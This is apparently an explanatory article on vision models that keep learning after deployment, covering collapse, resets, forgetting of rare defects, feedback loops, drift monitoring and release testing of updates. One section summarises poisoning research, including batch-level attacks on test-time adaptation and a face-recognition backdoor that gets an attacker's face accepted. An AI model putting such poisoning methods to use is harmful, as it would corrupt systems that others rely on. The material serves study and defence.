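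Tent and CoTTA did worse than no adaptation at every level. EATA held up on this network but not on a vision transformer, where it scored 38.5% at medium difficulty against 42.0% for the unadapted model. The best performer was also the simplest. It learns with EATA's loss, without the penalty, and returns to the original weights every 1,000 updates. (Press and colleagues call any fall below the unadapted model a collapse, which is a looser definition than the one used here.)

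Resets work because the model adapts quickly and degrades slowly. In the team's tests, accuracy on a new disturbance peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, and then fell more slowly than it had risen. A reset therefore causes a short stretch of poor predictions. On a set of held-out disturbances, accuracy was 42.1% with resets every 125 updates, 46.7% with resets every 1,000 and 46.4% with resets every 2,000, so the exact interval matters little as long as it isn't too short.

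Early improvement does not reliably predict later performance. Press and colleagues analysed a small theoretical model in which some runs improved and stayed good while others improved and then collapsed, depending on the properties of the noise. The adapted weights also grew steadily in a real network, but they reached extreme values only after accuracy had collapsed.

Even these runs are short compared with a camera's working life. A camera recording 25 frames a second produces 7.5 million images in about three and a half days.

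### Settings that nobody can check

Every method has settings, such as the step size, which controls how much each update changes the weights. In experiments by Sójka and colleagues, increasing CoTTA's step size tenfold cut its accuracy on a long ten-class test from 56.0% to 10.3%, about the same as guessing.

*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) compared ten methods under common conditions and found that choosing good settings is very difficult, because each update affects how the model handles every later batch. Results also varied greatly with the starting model. No method coped with all the common kinds of change in the data, even with the most favourable settings.

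Developers normally choose settings by measuring accuracy on labelled images, which a camera learning without labels doesn't have. Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński tried choosing them without test labels in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024). Only one adaptation method stayed reliable however they chose its settings, and it returns to the original model at every step, so it doesn't carry forward anything it learns. The selection strategies that worked consistently all used either a few labelled test images or the original training data. A maker who wants a self-learning camera to run unattended probably still needs some labelled images from a representative site.

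### What newer methods have fixed

A fixed reset schedule may act too late or throw away useful learning. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, trigger resets when the predictions become unusually concentrated. Their software averages the model's raw scores over a batch, converts them into class probabilities p̂(c) and computes

C = Σ p̂(c) ln p̂(c)

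With 1,000 classes, C ranges from −6.9, when the probability is spread evenly, to 0, when one class has all of it. When C rises above its running average, the software resets the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to start. It resets more layers the further C exceeds the average.

On the hard level of CCC, this raised accuracy to 22.2%, from 15.4% for the best previous combination. The gain is large, but the model still misclassifies almost four images in five. The team tuned its settings on a small part of the hard level, which may favour its method there. In a separate test on one part of the benchmark, accuracy was 21.4% with partial resets and 16.0% with complete ones.

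Lim and colleagues also re-ran the older methods. In their test, EATA scored 0.8% on the hard level, compared with 8.7% in *RDumb*. Both teams used the same benchmark and type of network, so a method's stability may depend on implementation details that a data sheet would not include.

*The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes another method that avoids learning from the latest predictions alone. Before deployment, the method uses the network's frozen final layer to calculate where each class's internal features should lie. During use, it moves only features already close to the target for their predicted class. It also stores one image per class and restores the original model if more than a quarter of the stored images start to receive the same label.

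The team tested this method and six others on foggy photographs, one image at a time, in 100 runs that differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the images. Three methods published between 2024 and 2026 fell below 5% accuracy in 66%, 33% and 62% of the runs. The new method never fell that low and averaged 59.0%. Two older methods, EATA and SAR, also never fell below 5%, but they averaged 46.2% and 33.2%.

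Those failures matter to anyone who approves a product after one trial. A camera using one of the three unstable methods could pass its acceptance test and then fail at the next site, even with the same software and weather, because objects passed in a different order.

### Why video is harder than a shuffled benchmark

Standard benchmarks shuffle their images, so a batch of 64 shows 64 different objects. A forklift that stands in front of a real camera for ten seconds appears in 250 consecutive frames. If the model misreads it, all 250 frames push the weights in the same wrong direction. Mistakes on 250 unrelated objects would push the weights in different directions and partly cancel out.

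A skewed mix of classes also distorts the normalisation statistics. Suppose a channel in the network outputs about 10 for a scratched part and about 0 for a clean one. If half the training parts were scratched, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 5, so the layer converts the output for a scratched part to +1 and for a clean part to −1. In service, a batch may contain only clean parts, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If a slight smudge on a clean part produces an output of 0.5, the layer now converts it to (0.5 − 0)/0.5 = +1, the same value a scratched part had in training.

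In *ADVMEM*, Alhuwaider, Alfarra and colleagues (2025) tested how real video affects self-updating models. They cut more than 220,000 pictures of about 23,000 objects in 21 classes from online videos and added disturbances such as noise or fog. In one test, the model saw a single frame of each object in shuffled order. In another, it saw each object's frames in sequence, one object at a time. In the hardest test, objects of the same class also arrived in bursts, as cars might at rush hour. The table gives error rates in per cent.

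| Method | Single frames, shuffled | Clips in random order | Clips in bursts by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 62.4 | not reported | not reported |
| Tent | 46.8 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| SHOT-IM | 39.3 | 94.7 | 95.1 |
| RoTTA | 53.4 | 51.3 | 79.3 |

SHOT-IM, the best method on shuffled frames, became about as inaccurate as random guessing among 21 classes. It rewards a model for making confident predictions that are spread over many classes. This suits a varied batch, but a batch of 64 here contained only about seven different objects, so the method pushed the model to spread a few objects over too many labels. RoTTA learns from a store of recent images balanced by class, which protected it until the bursts began. A locked model's predictions don't depend on the order of the images, so its error on the clips should be close to 62.4%. All three methods probably did worse than the locked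 model in the hardest test.

A smaller experiment by the same team separates the effects of repeated classes and repeated images. On CIFAR-10-C, the unadapted model had an error rate of 44.1%. When images of the same class arrived together, re-estimating the normalisation statistics alone raised the error rate to 75.4%, while CoTTA's was 75.5% and RoTTA's was 27.6%. When the team also duplicated images to imitate a clip, CoTTA's error rate rose to 89.1% and RoTTA's to 66.8%. RoTTA's store can balance the classes but doesn't help much if the images in each class are nearly identical.

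Alhuwaider and colleagues suspected that starting with an empty store was part of the problem. They filled it before use with synthetic images, each made by altering random noise until the model assigned it a chosen class. For SHOT-IM with such a store, this cut the error on clips in random order from 93.4% to 48.9%. With bursts, the error fell only from 93.6% to 91.7%, and RoTTA's fell only from 79.3% to 75.5%.

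The order of images can also improve predictions. *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) estimates how likely each class is to follow another, for instance in pictures from a wildlife camera as a herd walks past, and uses this to adjust the predictions. If the order provides too little evidence, a gate returns the unadjusted prediction. *Test-Time Adaptation via Dual Distillation for Videos Under Severe Distribution Shifts* (Sacilotti, 2026) keeps a large vision-language model frozen and updates only a small added module, but still describes continuous video as challenging to adapt to. A good score on shuffled photographs is weak evidence of safety for a fixed camera, where the same few objects can fill the view for hours.

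### Forgetting rare but dangerous cases

An update can raise a system's average accuracy while making it more dangerous. Suppose a system inspects 100,000 parts, 100 of which are cracked. The original model passes 98% of the good parts and catches 95 of the cracked ones. After a month of learning, it passes 99% of the good parts but catches only 20 of the cracked ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
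| Good parts passed, out of 99,900 | 97,902 | 98,901 |
| Cracked parts caught, out of 100 | 95 | 20 |
| Overall accuracy | 98.0% | 98.9% |

Overall accuracy rose by almost a point, but the number of missed cracks rose from 5 to 80. An operator would notice fewer false alarms and might well be pleased.

Rare classes are vulnerable because few updates include them. The model adjusts its shared weights on thousands of images of good parts between one crack and the next, and those images provide no evidence of how the adjustments affect crack detection. Confidence filters can make this worse by discarding many of the few crack images that do arrive, if the model is less confident about cracks than about good parts.

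Hwang and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They let EATA adapt through fifteen disturbances in a row without a reset. It averaged 27.3% accuracy when the classes were shuffled and 7.6% when each class arrived in one long block, which leaves the other classes unseen for thousands of updates. Their own method stores images and periodically pulls their features back towards their original targets. It keeps each image's original stored label, because a drifting model could otherwise relabel its own store. But new images are stored under the model's own predictions, so a harmless scratch that the model confidently mistakes for a crack can replace a genuine crack in the store.

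ImageNet-C doesn't test the crack case directly, because all its classes are equally common and mistakes in every class count equally. Goodman and colleagues designed their Navy prototype to check for forgetting against a fixed test set, but this catches forgetting only in cases that someone thought to include. The section on testing updates discusses this further.

The concern extends beyond cameras. In *Position*, a paper on governing general-purpose AI, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) warn that continued learning could accidentally undo a safe model's safety training. They present this as a risk to prepare for and report no experiment.

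### Feedback loops through people and outcomes

Labels from people or later events can correct a model's mistakes, but only if they are independent of the model's output. Often they aren't.

In many factories, inspectors look only at the parts that the camera rejects. Suppose a new type of crack appears and the camera flags 30 of the first 100 cracked parts, depending on how the light falls. Inspectors confirm those 30. The other 70 go out to customers, and the software labels their images as good. If the 100 images look alike, a model that best fits these labels will give each one a 30% probability of showing a crack. With an alarm threshold of 50%, the retrained camera flags none of them, and inspectors never see that type of crack again. To prevent this, the plant would have to inspect some of the accepted parts too.

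A person's habits can also be part of the loop. Suppose a bottling-line camera adjusts its alarm threshold to the operator's decisions. If a busy operator dismisses alarms without looking, the camera will raise the threshold. It then records fewer alarms, which looks like an improvement.

The medical evidence concerns a subtler loop, in which a useful prediction changes the outcome. For example, a model warns that a patient is likely to die, doctors intervene, and the patient survives. The hospital's records now show the danger signs followed by survival, so a model retrained on them underestimates how dangerous those signs are.

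Vaid and colleagues simulated this in a 2023 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, using records of about 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two US hospital systems. A model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity (the share of surviving patients it correctly left unflagged) after one round of retraining on records that its own warnings had influenced. The study used patient records rather than images and simulated the doctors' responses, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to a camera, but the mechanism could. For example, a roadside camera that warns drivers about a dangerous bend and learns from later collisions would record fewer collisions because of its warnings, and could learn to stop giving them.

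### Poisoning: anyone in view can supply training data

Poisoning means deliberately feeding a learning system data that will make it learn something wrong. To poison an ordinary model, an attacker has to reach the maker's training data, but to poison a camera that keeps learning, it may be enough to stand in front of it. A misleading picture affects a locked model's answer only for that picture, but it can also affect a learning model's answers for other people and objects, possibly long after the attacker has left.

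In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu (2023) showed that malicious images can alter the predictions for unmodified images in the same batch, because many adaptation methods compute their statistics from the whole batch. The attack was highly effective against six adaptation methods on several benchmarks. Wu also studied two countermeasures and described the choice for makers as a trade-off between usefulness and security.

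If the software blends each batch into a running average with a weight of 0.1, a single batch moves the average a tenth of the way toward that batch's value, but ten similar batches in a row move it 65% of the way. A smaller weight gives more protection but slows adaptation to real fog by the same factor.

This problem also affects face recognition, because a system may add new templates after its own matches. Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic found in *Biometric Backdoors* (2019) that an attacker with access only to the camera could get a system to accept the attacker's face alongside the owner's. The attack succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts when the attacker knew which network the system used, and in around 15% of cases otherwise. The owner can still unlock the device as usual, so they may not notice the attack.

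The same team proposed a defence based on how templates change. Ordinary changes in angle or lighting tend to shift the stored face in different directions, whereas an attack keeps shifting it the same way. Their detector caught over 99% of attacks after two malicious updates. Its equal error rate, at which the share of attacks it misses equals the share of genuine updates it wrongly blocks, was between 7% and 14%. It blocks a noticeable share of genuine updates because some genuine changes, such as a growing beard, also shift the face in one direction for weeks.

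The safeguards against accidental failure only partly protect against attacks. A confidence filter is weak protection because a malicious image can produce a confident prediction. Frozen teachers and penalties on weight changes limit how much an attacker can change the model. A reset removes the malicious learning along with everything else the system has learned, but it can start learning from the same attacker again immediately afterward.

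## How a system can tell that its accuracy is falling

Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the correct answers, and a vision system in use has few or none of those answers. A model that stopped detecting cracks last week still gives every image a label and a confidence score, so its log looks normal. Monitoring therefore relies on indirect signs, such as unfamiliar images or unusual confidence scores, or on people checking a small sample of predictions.

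### Comparing new images with a reference set

The maker can store a reference set of images from a period when the model worked well, and test whether recent images could plausibly come from the same source. Raw pixels are a poor basis for this because each image has thousands of them. The software instead condenses each image into a few numbers, which may be the network's internal features or its final class probabilities. It then compares the old and new values of each number, for example with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

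Z = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|

where F(z) is the share of images with a value of z or less. Say the "scratch" probability is at most 0.1 for 90% of 200 reference images but for only 70% of the latest 200. The gap is then at least 0.20. For a single comparison at the usual 5% significance level, a gap of about 0.14 is enough to count as drift. With ten classes there are ten chances of a false alarm, so a standard correction (Bonferroni's) holds each comparison to 0.5%, which raises the bar to about 0.17. This gap still exceeds it.

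In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several such tests on small images altered with noise, rotations, missing classes and other changes. Testing each class probability separately worked best overall, and classifiers already produce these probabilities. This method detected 19% of the changes from 10 new images, 47% from 100 and 79% from 10,000. With 100 images, it detected 82% of the large changes but 14% of the small ones. Even with 10,000, it detected only 54% of the small ones.

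Some of the changes the test can detect are harmless. In one experiment, it correctly detected that objects had been photographed from new angles, but the classifier was just as accurate on them. It even raised an alarm on a standard set of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the test images slant differently from those in the training images.

To separate harmful changes from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to distinguish new images from reference images. A person then labels the images that this classifier most confidently classifies as new, and the change counts as harmful if the original model gets many of them wrong. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. But because the chosen images are the most unusual ones, the model's accuracy on them can be well below its overall accuracy.

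### Features and outputs can disagree

An alarm based on a model's internal features can go off when its predictions haven't changed. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with two chest X-ray classifiers. They altered the features only in directions that don't affect the final layer's output, so all 18 outputs stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. An alarm monitoring the features went off in all six trials, while one monitoring the outputs never did.

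The team also applied 30 artificial disturbances to the images, such as blur and lower contrast. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. Shifts in the output probabilities best predicted a worse Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answers. Shifts in the features, however, best predicted a worse AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with a disease above a random patient without it.

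The two classifiers were mediocre on these images, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, but the features of two better classifiers also changed without affecting their outputs. The team then deliberately shifted the outputs of the better two. The feature monitor detected none of the six shifts, while the output monitor detected the four larger ones. Makers who can run both monitors therefore have good reason to do so.

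### Chest X-rays during COVID-19

Real hospital data show a similar disagreement. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital group in Ontario. A fixed model checked each image for 14 findings. The team tracked the model's average AUROC and ran a drift test on a combination of image features and model outputs. The test compared 500 images from one period with 500 from a later period, with a 30-day gap between the two periods.

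The AUROC barely changed when the first wave of COVID-19 arrived. The drift test detected both the start and the end of the wave, though with a delay.

Both results can be right. The AUROC measured how well the model detected its 14 findings, which did not include COVID-19. A model can detect fluid in the lungs as well as before while having no label for a new disease that many patients now have. Averaging can also hide a decline. When the team changed the mix of patients from two hospital sites, the average scores changed by less than 3%, but the scores for individual findings changed more.

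The drift test had weaknesses too. Kore and colleagues did not correct its results for repeated testing, so some of the apparent detections could be due to chance. In a separate experiment, they gradually raised the share of men among the patients. With 500 images in each set, the test's results were never close to statistically significant. With 4,000, it detected the change once the added men made up 40% of the new set. A small clinic may need months to take 4,000 X-rays. The test's sensitivity also varied between patient groups, for reasons the team could not explain. It detected added patients aged 18 to 35 when they made up 5% of the new set, but detected added patients over 65 only when they made up 30%.

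### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Drift tests indicate that something has changed but not how many predictions are wrong. The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence, but models are often overconfident on unfamiliar images. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposed average thresholded confidence, which uses labelled images once, before deployment, to set a threshold.

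Suppose a model gets 920 of 1,000 labelled images right. The software sets a confidence threshold, say 0.71, that exactly 80 of those images fall below, to match the 80 errors. After deployment, it counts how many new images fall below 0.71. If 210 of the next 1,000 do, it estimates the accuracy at 79%. The estimate is correct if the model gets 210 images wrong, even if they are not the same 210.

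The table shows how far the estimates were from the true accuracy on average, in percentage points, after a standard correction for overconfidence.

| Test images | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial disturbances | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial disturbances | 11.9 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
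| Everyday objects, familiar types | 16.1 | 10.3 |
| Everyday objects, new types within each class | 29.9 | 18.3 |

The last row is the most worrying for an inspection camera, because a new kind of crack is a new type within an existing class. An estimate off by 18 points could hide a serious failure.

Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled images in all cases. Without assumptions about the classifier, a method can work out the accuracy only if the old labelled data and the new images together determine P(y|x), the probability that each label is correct for a given image. The new images alone can't determine it. When the plant in the earlier example began to accept short scratches, the camera's accuracy changed but its images did not, so any estimate based on the images would have stayed the same.

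Even when the images change, the same change can accompany either a rise or a fall in accuracy. For example, half the parts at a repair bench might be defective, with a dark mark on 90% of the defective parts and 20% of the good ones. A camera system that rejects every marked part would be wrong about 15% of the time. Suppose the share of marked parts later rises from 55% to 76%. If this is because 80% of the parts are now defective, the error rate falls to 12%. If marks have become more common but marked and unmarked parts are each as likely to be defective as before, the error rate rises to about 16.5%.

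Garg and colleagues assume a fixed classifier, so their estimate can also fail when the model keeps learning. Tent trains the model to be more confident. If this eventually raises the confidence of every prediction above 0.71, the estimated accuracy is 100%, however many predictions are wrong.

*AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) estimates a model's accuracy as it adapts. The method repeats each prediction with random parts of the network switched off and counts how often the answer differs from the normal one. More disagreement suggests lower accuracy. A simple version could overestimate the accuracy of a collapsed model, which gives the same answer every time, so the team adjusted the formula for failed adaptation. Across six adaptation methods, its estimates were on average 19.8 percentage points closer to the true accuracy than those of four alternatives, but it does not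 guarantee a limit on false alarms.

### Small samples labelled by people

Checking a random sample by hand avoids these assumptions. If inspectors label 400 random images and find that the system got 20 wrong, its error rate is probably between 3% and 8%. That is precise enough to detect a large drop in accuracy, but not a rise in the error rate from 4% to 6%. Halving the uncertainty requires four times as many images.

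Rare defects need a different sample, because if one part in a thousand is cracked, 400 random images will most likely contain no cracks. Inspectors can check more of the images that the model gives at least a small probability of showing a crack, and weight the results to correct for the extra checks. They also need to check some images that the model rates as free of cracks, to avoid the feedback loop described earlier.

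Kore and colleagues point out that a sample with a fixed composition can also become misleading. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of steel parts and 20% of aluminium parts, and inspectors check 90 steel and 10 aluminium parts each month because that matches production. They measure an error rate of about 6.5%. If production then switches to 90% aluminium, the true rate rises to 18.5%, but the monthly check still gives about 6.5%. A drift test could show that the plant needs a new sample.

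### Why repeated checking breaks an ordinary test

A test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single use. If a camera runs an independent test every day, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%, after two weeks and 99% after three months. Adding each day's data to one growing sample slows this increase but doesn't prevent it, because every check adds another chance of a false alarm.

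A system that checks its accuracy repeatedly can use a 95% confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each check. There is a 95% chance that every interval contains the true value at the time of its check, however many checks the system makes. An ordinary 95% confidence interval gives that assurance only for a single check at a time chosen in advance.

One crude way to build such a sequence is to divide the 5% risk among the intervals in advance. The first interval gets 2.5%, the second 1.25%, and each later one half the risk of the one before, so the total never exceeds 5%. The later intervals become very wide, since the tenth can have only a 0.005% chance of missing. Better constructions, including the one in the next method, use the data more efficiently, but all of them need wider intervals than a single test.

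### An alarm for a model that keeps changing

Earlier researchers had used confidence sequences to monitor fixed models with labelled data. Schirmer and colleagues extended the approach to a model that changes after every batch and receives no labels. They track the average error since deployment:

R̄(t) = (1/t) × [R₁(p₁) + R₂(p₂) + … + R_t(p_t)]

where p_k is the version of the model in use for batch k and R_k(p_k) is its expected error rate on images like those in that batch. The alarm goes off when

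L(t) > U + ε

where L(t) is the lower end of the confidence sequence for this average, U is an upper limit on the original model's error before deployment, and ε is the increase that the operator will tolerate.

To calculate L(t) without labels, the method calls a prediction uncertain if its confidence falls below a threshold. The true error rate is then

share uncertain − share uncertain but right + share confident but wrong

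The camera can count only the first of these shares. Schirmer and colleagues replace the other two terms with one number from labelled images collected before deployment, the share that was uncertain but right:

lower bound on error = share uncertain in use − share uncertain but right before deployment

For example, if 5% of the labelled images had uncertain but correct predictions, and 40% of images in use have uncertain predictions, the estimated error rate is at least 35%. The software then subtracts an allowance for random variation.

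The threshold can't stay fixed, for the same reason that thresholded confidence fails. So after each update, the software runs the new model on the same labelled images and chooses the threshold that best separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The team used 1,000 labelled images and, in its ImageNet tests, batches of 32, so checking an update took about 30 times as many predictions as the batch itself. Using only 100 made little difference, apart from a slight delay when the images changed gradually.

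The bound is valid only if, averaged over time,

share uncertain but right in use ≤ share uncertain but right before deployment + share confident but wrong in use

Fog that lowers a model's confidence without causing mistakes increases the left side and can cause a false alarm. Confident mistakes make the condition easier to meet, but they also push the bound further below the true error, so the alarm may come late or not at all. The method therefore limits false alarms but gives no guarantee against missed alarms. Checking the condition also requires labels for the images in use, which the method is meant to work without.

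### What the alarm caught and what it missed

Schirmer and colleagues set the tolerance at 5 percentage points and allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm over the whole deployment. They tested Tent, CoTTA, SAR and SHOT (SHOT-IM with pseudo-labels added). They also tested T3A and STAD, which change only the network's final layer.

| Images | Method | Error above the limit? | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
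| ImageNet, no change | Tent, CoTTA, SAR, SHOT | No | None |
| ImageNet, heavy noise | Tent, CoTTA, SAR, SHOT | Yes | Within 25 batches |
| School portraits from 1970–2013, model trained on 1930–1969 | Tent, CoTTA, SAR, SHOT | Yes | Yes |
| Satellite images from 2015–2017, model trained on 2002–2014 | Tent, CoTTA, SAR, SHOT | No, but it rose steadily | None |
| ImageNet, light noise, learning steps far too large | Tent | Yes, the model collapsed | Soon after the collapse |
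| ImageNet, heavy noise | T3A, STAD | Yes | Missed when based on confidence |

When the noise increased gradually, the alarm went off only a little later than an alarm that used the correct label for every image. An alarm that simply treated the model's uncertainty as its error rate missed most of the real failures in that experiment, and in another test with CoTTA it raised a false alarm on unchanged images.

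The collapse result is encouraging because a collapsed model can be very confident. The labelled images probably made the difference. Once the model gets nearly all of them wrong, the best threshold classes almost every prediction as uncertain.

T3A and STAD failed because their updates left the confidence scores too similar to separate right answers from wrong ones. Measuring the distance from each image's features to the typical features of the nearest class gave a tighter bound. A maker therefore has to test the alarm with the adaptation method that the product uses.

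A few human labels can help as well. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, used one human-labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones at each step. A second model labels all of them, and its labels are compared with the human ones to measure how far they distort the estimated error. If the error rate estimated from the second model's labels is 12%, but those labels understate the error by 3 points on the human-labelled images, the corrected estimate is 15%. The corrected estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, though a better model allows earlier alarms.

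In a test with gradually increasing noise, the true error passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, after people had labelled some 760 images. This was only about 40 steps earlier than a method using the human labels alone. The label-free alarm from Schirmer and colleagues never went off. However, the test used a fixed model, and they had found their way of setting the threshold less suitable for fixed models, so the result doesn't show that the alarm would also fail on an adapting one.

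### Slow and late changes

An error rate averaged over the whole deployment reacts slowly to late failures. Suppose a camera's error rate is 20% for ten months and then jumps to 40%. If the limit is 25%, the average takes another three months and ten days to cross it, and the allowance for random variation adds more delay. Restarting the average every month would speed up the alarm, but the allowed risk of a false alarm would have to be divided among the restarts.

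Drift tests have a similar problem if the reference set moves forward in time. If a lamp loses 1% of its brightness each month and the software compares each month with the one two months earlier, the difference never exceeds 2%, even though the lamp is 21% dimmer after two years. A fixed reference set would reveal this change, but it would also trigger alarms for harmless changes, such as the lower winter sun.

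### Video and false alarms

The false-alarm guarantee assumes that images are independent, and Schirmer and colleagues shuffled their test images. Consecutive video frames are not independent, so hundreds of uncertain predictions about one parked forklift can amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

*The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how related observations affect a similar kind of alarm, using forecasts of quantities such as electricity use and weather rather than images. Each forecast covered 96 time steps, so two consecutive forecasts shared 95 of the values used to score them. In a simulation where nothing harmful happened, the alarm should have gone off in at most about 3 of 60 runs. It went off in 2 or 3 runs when every forecast had fresh values, and in 58 or 59 when the values overlapped.

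In the simulation with a correctly specified model, using only every 96th score restored the guarantee. On real data with an adapting model, the same change reduced the runs with false alarms from all 45 to 10 or 11. A camera maker could similarly count each object once instead of once per frame, but would still need to measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary footage from the site.

### When adaptation hides the change

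An adapting model can also remove the changes that a drift test measures. In the earlier fog example, re-estimating the normalisation statistics cancelled the effect of the fog, so a monitor reading the rescaled values would not detect it.

Han and colleagues observed this effect in their forecasts. After they introduced a lasting change, a detector monitoring the original frozen model's errors raised an alarm within 960 time steps in 28 of 45 runs. The same detector raised none when monitoring the adapting model's errors. In the 45 matching runs without the change, it raised no false alarms on the frozen model's errors.

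The lack of alarms was partly justified. On four of the five data sets, the adapting model made smaller errors than the frozen one after the change, but on the weather data its errors were at least twice as large. The adapting model did worse than the frozen one in 29 of the 30 evaluations with realistic delays in feedback.

A camera can keep a frozen copy of its original model and run drift tests on that copy's features and outputs. This takes extra memory and a second prediction for each image checked. These tests can detect that conditions have changed even after the working model has adapted to them. Finding out which model is now more accurate still takes some labelled images.

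## How an update is tested before it is used

A release test compares the updated model, called the candidate, with the model in use before anyone relies on the candidate's answers. Both models classify the same test images, and the candidate takes over only if it meets criteria fixed in advance. The correct labels have to come from people or from a later check, such as cutting open the weld shown in an image. If they came from the model in use, the test would count every mistake the candidate corrects as a new error.

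### How many images a comparison takes

Using the same images for both models saves labels. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, cancel out, and only those that exactly one model gets right affect the result. If d is the share of such images and δ is the loss of accuracy that the test must catch, the number of images needed is approximately

n = (z₁√d + z₂√(d − δ²))² / δ²

Here z₁ = 1.645 allows a 5% chance of reporting a loss when there is none, and z₂ = 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

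Suppose only one of the two models is right on 4% of images, and the maker wants to detect a one-percentage-point loss in accuracy. Then the old model alone is right on 2.5% of images and the candidate alone on 1.5%. The formula gives (1.645 × 0.2 + 0.842 × 0.19975)² / 0.01², or about 2,500 images. If each model had its own test images and an accuracy of about 95%, the test would need about 5,900 images per model.

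| Images that exactly one model gets right | To catch a 1-point loss | To catch a 0.5-point loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,200 | 4,900 |
| 4% | 2,500 | 9,900 |
| 10% | 6,200 | 24,700 |

A camera that updates daily and uses 2,500 new images each time needs about 900,000 labelled images a year. At five seconds per label, that takes three and a half hours a day. The formula also assumes that the images are independent, but 2,500 consecutive video frames cover only 100 seconds of production.

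### Finding no harm is weak evidence of safety

The maker can follow a rule of refusing a candidate only if the test shows that it is worse, or of accepting it only if the test rules out a loss of a full percentage point. If the test does neither, the candidate is accepted under the first rule and refused under the second. The table gives approximate chances of acceptance when, on 4% of images, one model is right and the other is wrong.

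| Test images | Rule | Candidate that is 1 point worse | Candidate that is equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | Refuse only if shown to be worse | 20% | 95% |
| 2,500 | Accept only if a 1-point loss is ruled out | 5% | 80% |
| 250 | Refuse only if shown to be worse | 80% | 95% |
| 250 | Accept only if a 1-point loss is ruled out | 5% | 20% |

A maker who tests less gets more updates approved under the lenient rule, including bad ones. Under the strict rule, a small test mainly blocks good updates.

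The difference between the two rules grows when a maker tests many groups of images separately, such as one group per defect type. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated a candidate that lost 2.2 points on one of 32 groups, where the limit was 2. With 512 examples per group, the lenient rule released it in 99.7% of trials and the strict rule in 2.6%. The lenient rule did so badly partly because it included the usual correction for multiple tests, which requires stronger evidence of harm in each group. The strict rule needs no such correction because the candidate has to pass in every group. Many of those releases would have done little damage, because the loss was only just over the limit.

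Requiring an update to pass in every group makes even good updates hard to release. If a candidate as good as the current model has an 80% chance of passing for each of ten defect types, and the results are independent, it has an 11% chance of passing all ten. When Zhang and colleagues applied strict rules to real images of digits, the old model stayed in use in every run because there were too few test images. This happened even in an experiment where the candidates were more accurate on average.

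### Labelling only the disagreements

If the old and new models give an image the same answer, its label can't affect the comparison, so nobody needs to label it. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, built this into a tool that tests each new version of a model automatically. They calculated that when the two models disagree on 10% of images, measuring a change in accuracy to within one percentage point, with 99.99% reliability, requires about 21,900 images. People have to label only 2,188 of them, which takes about three hours at five seconds each.

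Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, showed that some updates need no labels at all. The change in accuracy can't exceed the share of images on which the models disagree:

|change in accuracy| ≤ share of images with different answers

If a test on unlabelled images shows that the current and candidate models disagree on less than 1% of cases, the candidate can't be more than one percentage point less accurate. For other updates, the method labels a sample of the disagreements until there is enough evidence. It uses a confidence sequence, so the tester can check the result at any time. In trials that mostly used classifiers working on precomputed features, 56% of harmless updates passed without any labels. When labels were needed, the median number was 327, compared with 2,906 when people labelled randomly chosen images.

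This bound limits how far overall accuracy can fall but does little to prevent missed rare defects. In the earlier example, an inspection system went from missing 5 cracks to missing 80, but the 75 newly missed cracks were only 0.075% of all parts. Cracks need a separate test because an update could miss nearly all of them while disagreeing with the old model on far less than 1% of images.

### Rare hazards and the rule of three

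A maker may want to show that a camera misses fewer than one crack in a thousand. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses among n cracked parts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that a clean test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. To support a limit of 0.1%, the camera must inspect about 3,000 cracked parts without a miss. If it misses one, it must inspect about 4,750 in total, with no further misses, to support the same limit.

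A model that meets the limit can easily fail such a test. With a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of detecting all 3,000 cracked parts. With a miss rate of 0.01%, the chance is 74%.

If one part in a thousand is cracked, collecting 3,000 cracked parts means inspecting three million. Makers can build a library of defective parts over several years, but 3,000 photographs of 100 cracks, 30 of each, are much weaker evidence than photographs of 3,000 different cracks. The library also can't include a type of crack that nobody has seen yet.

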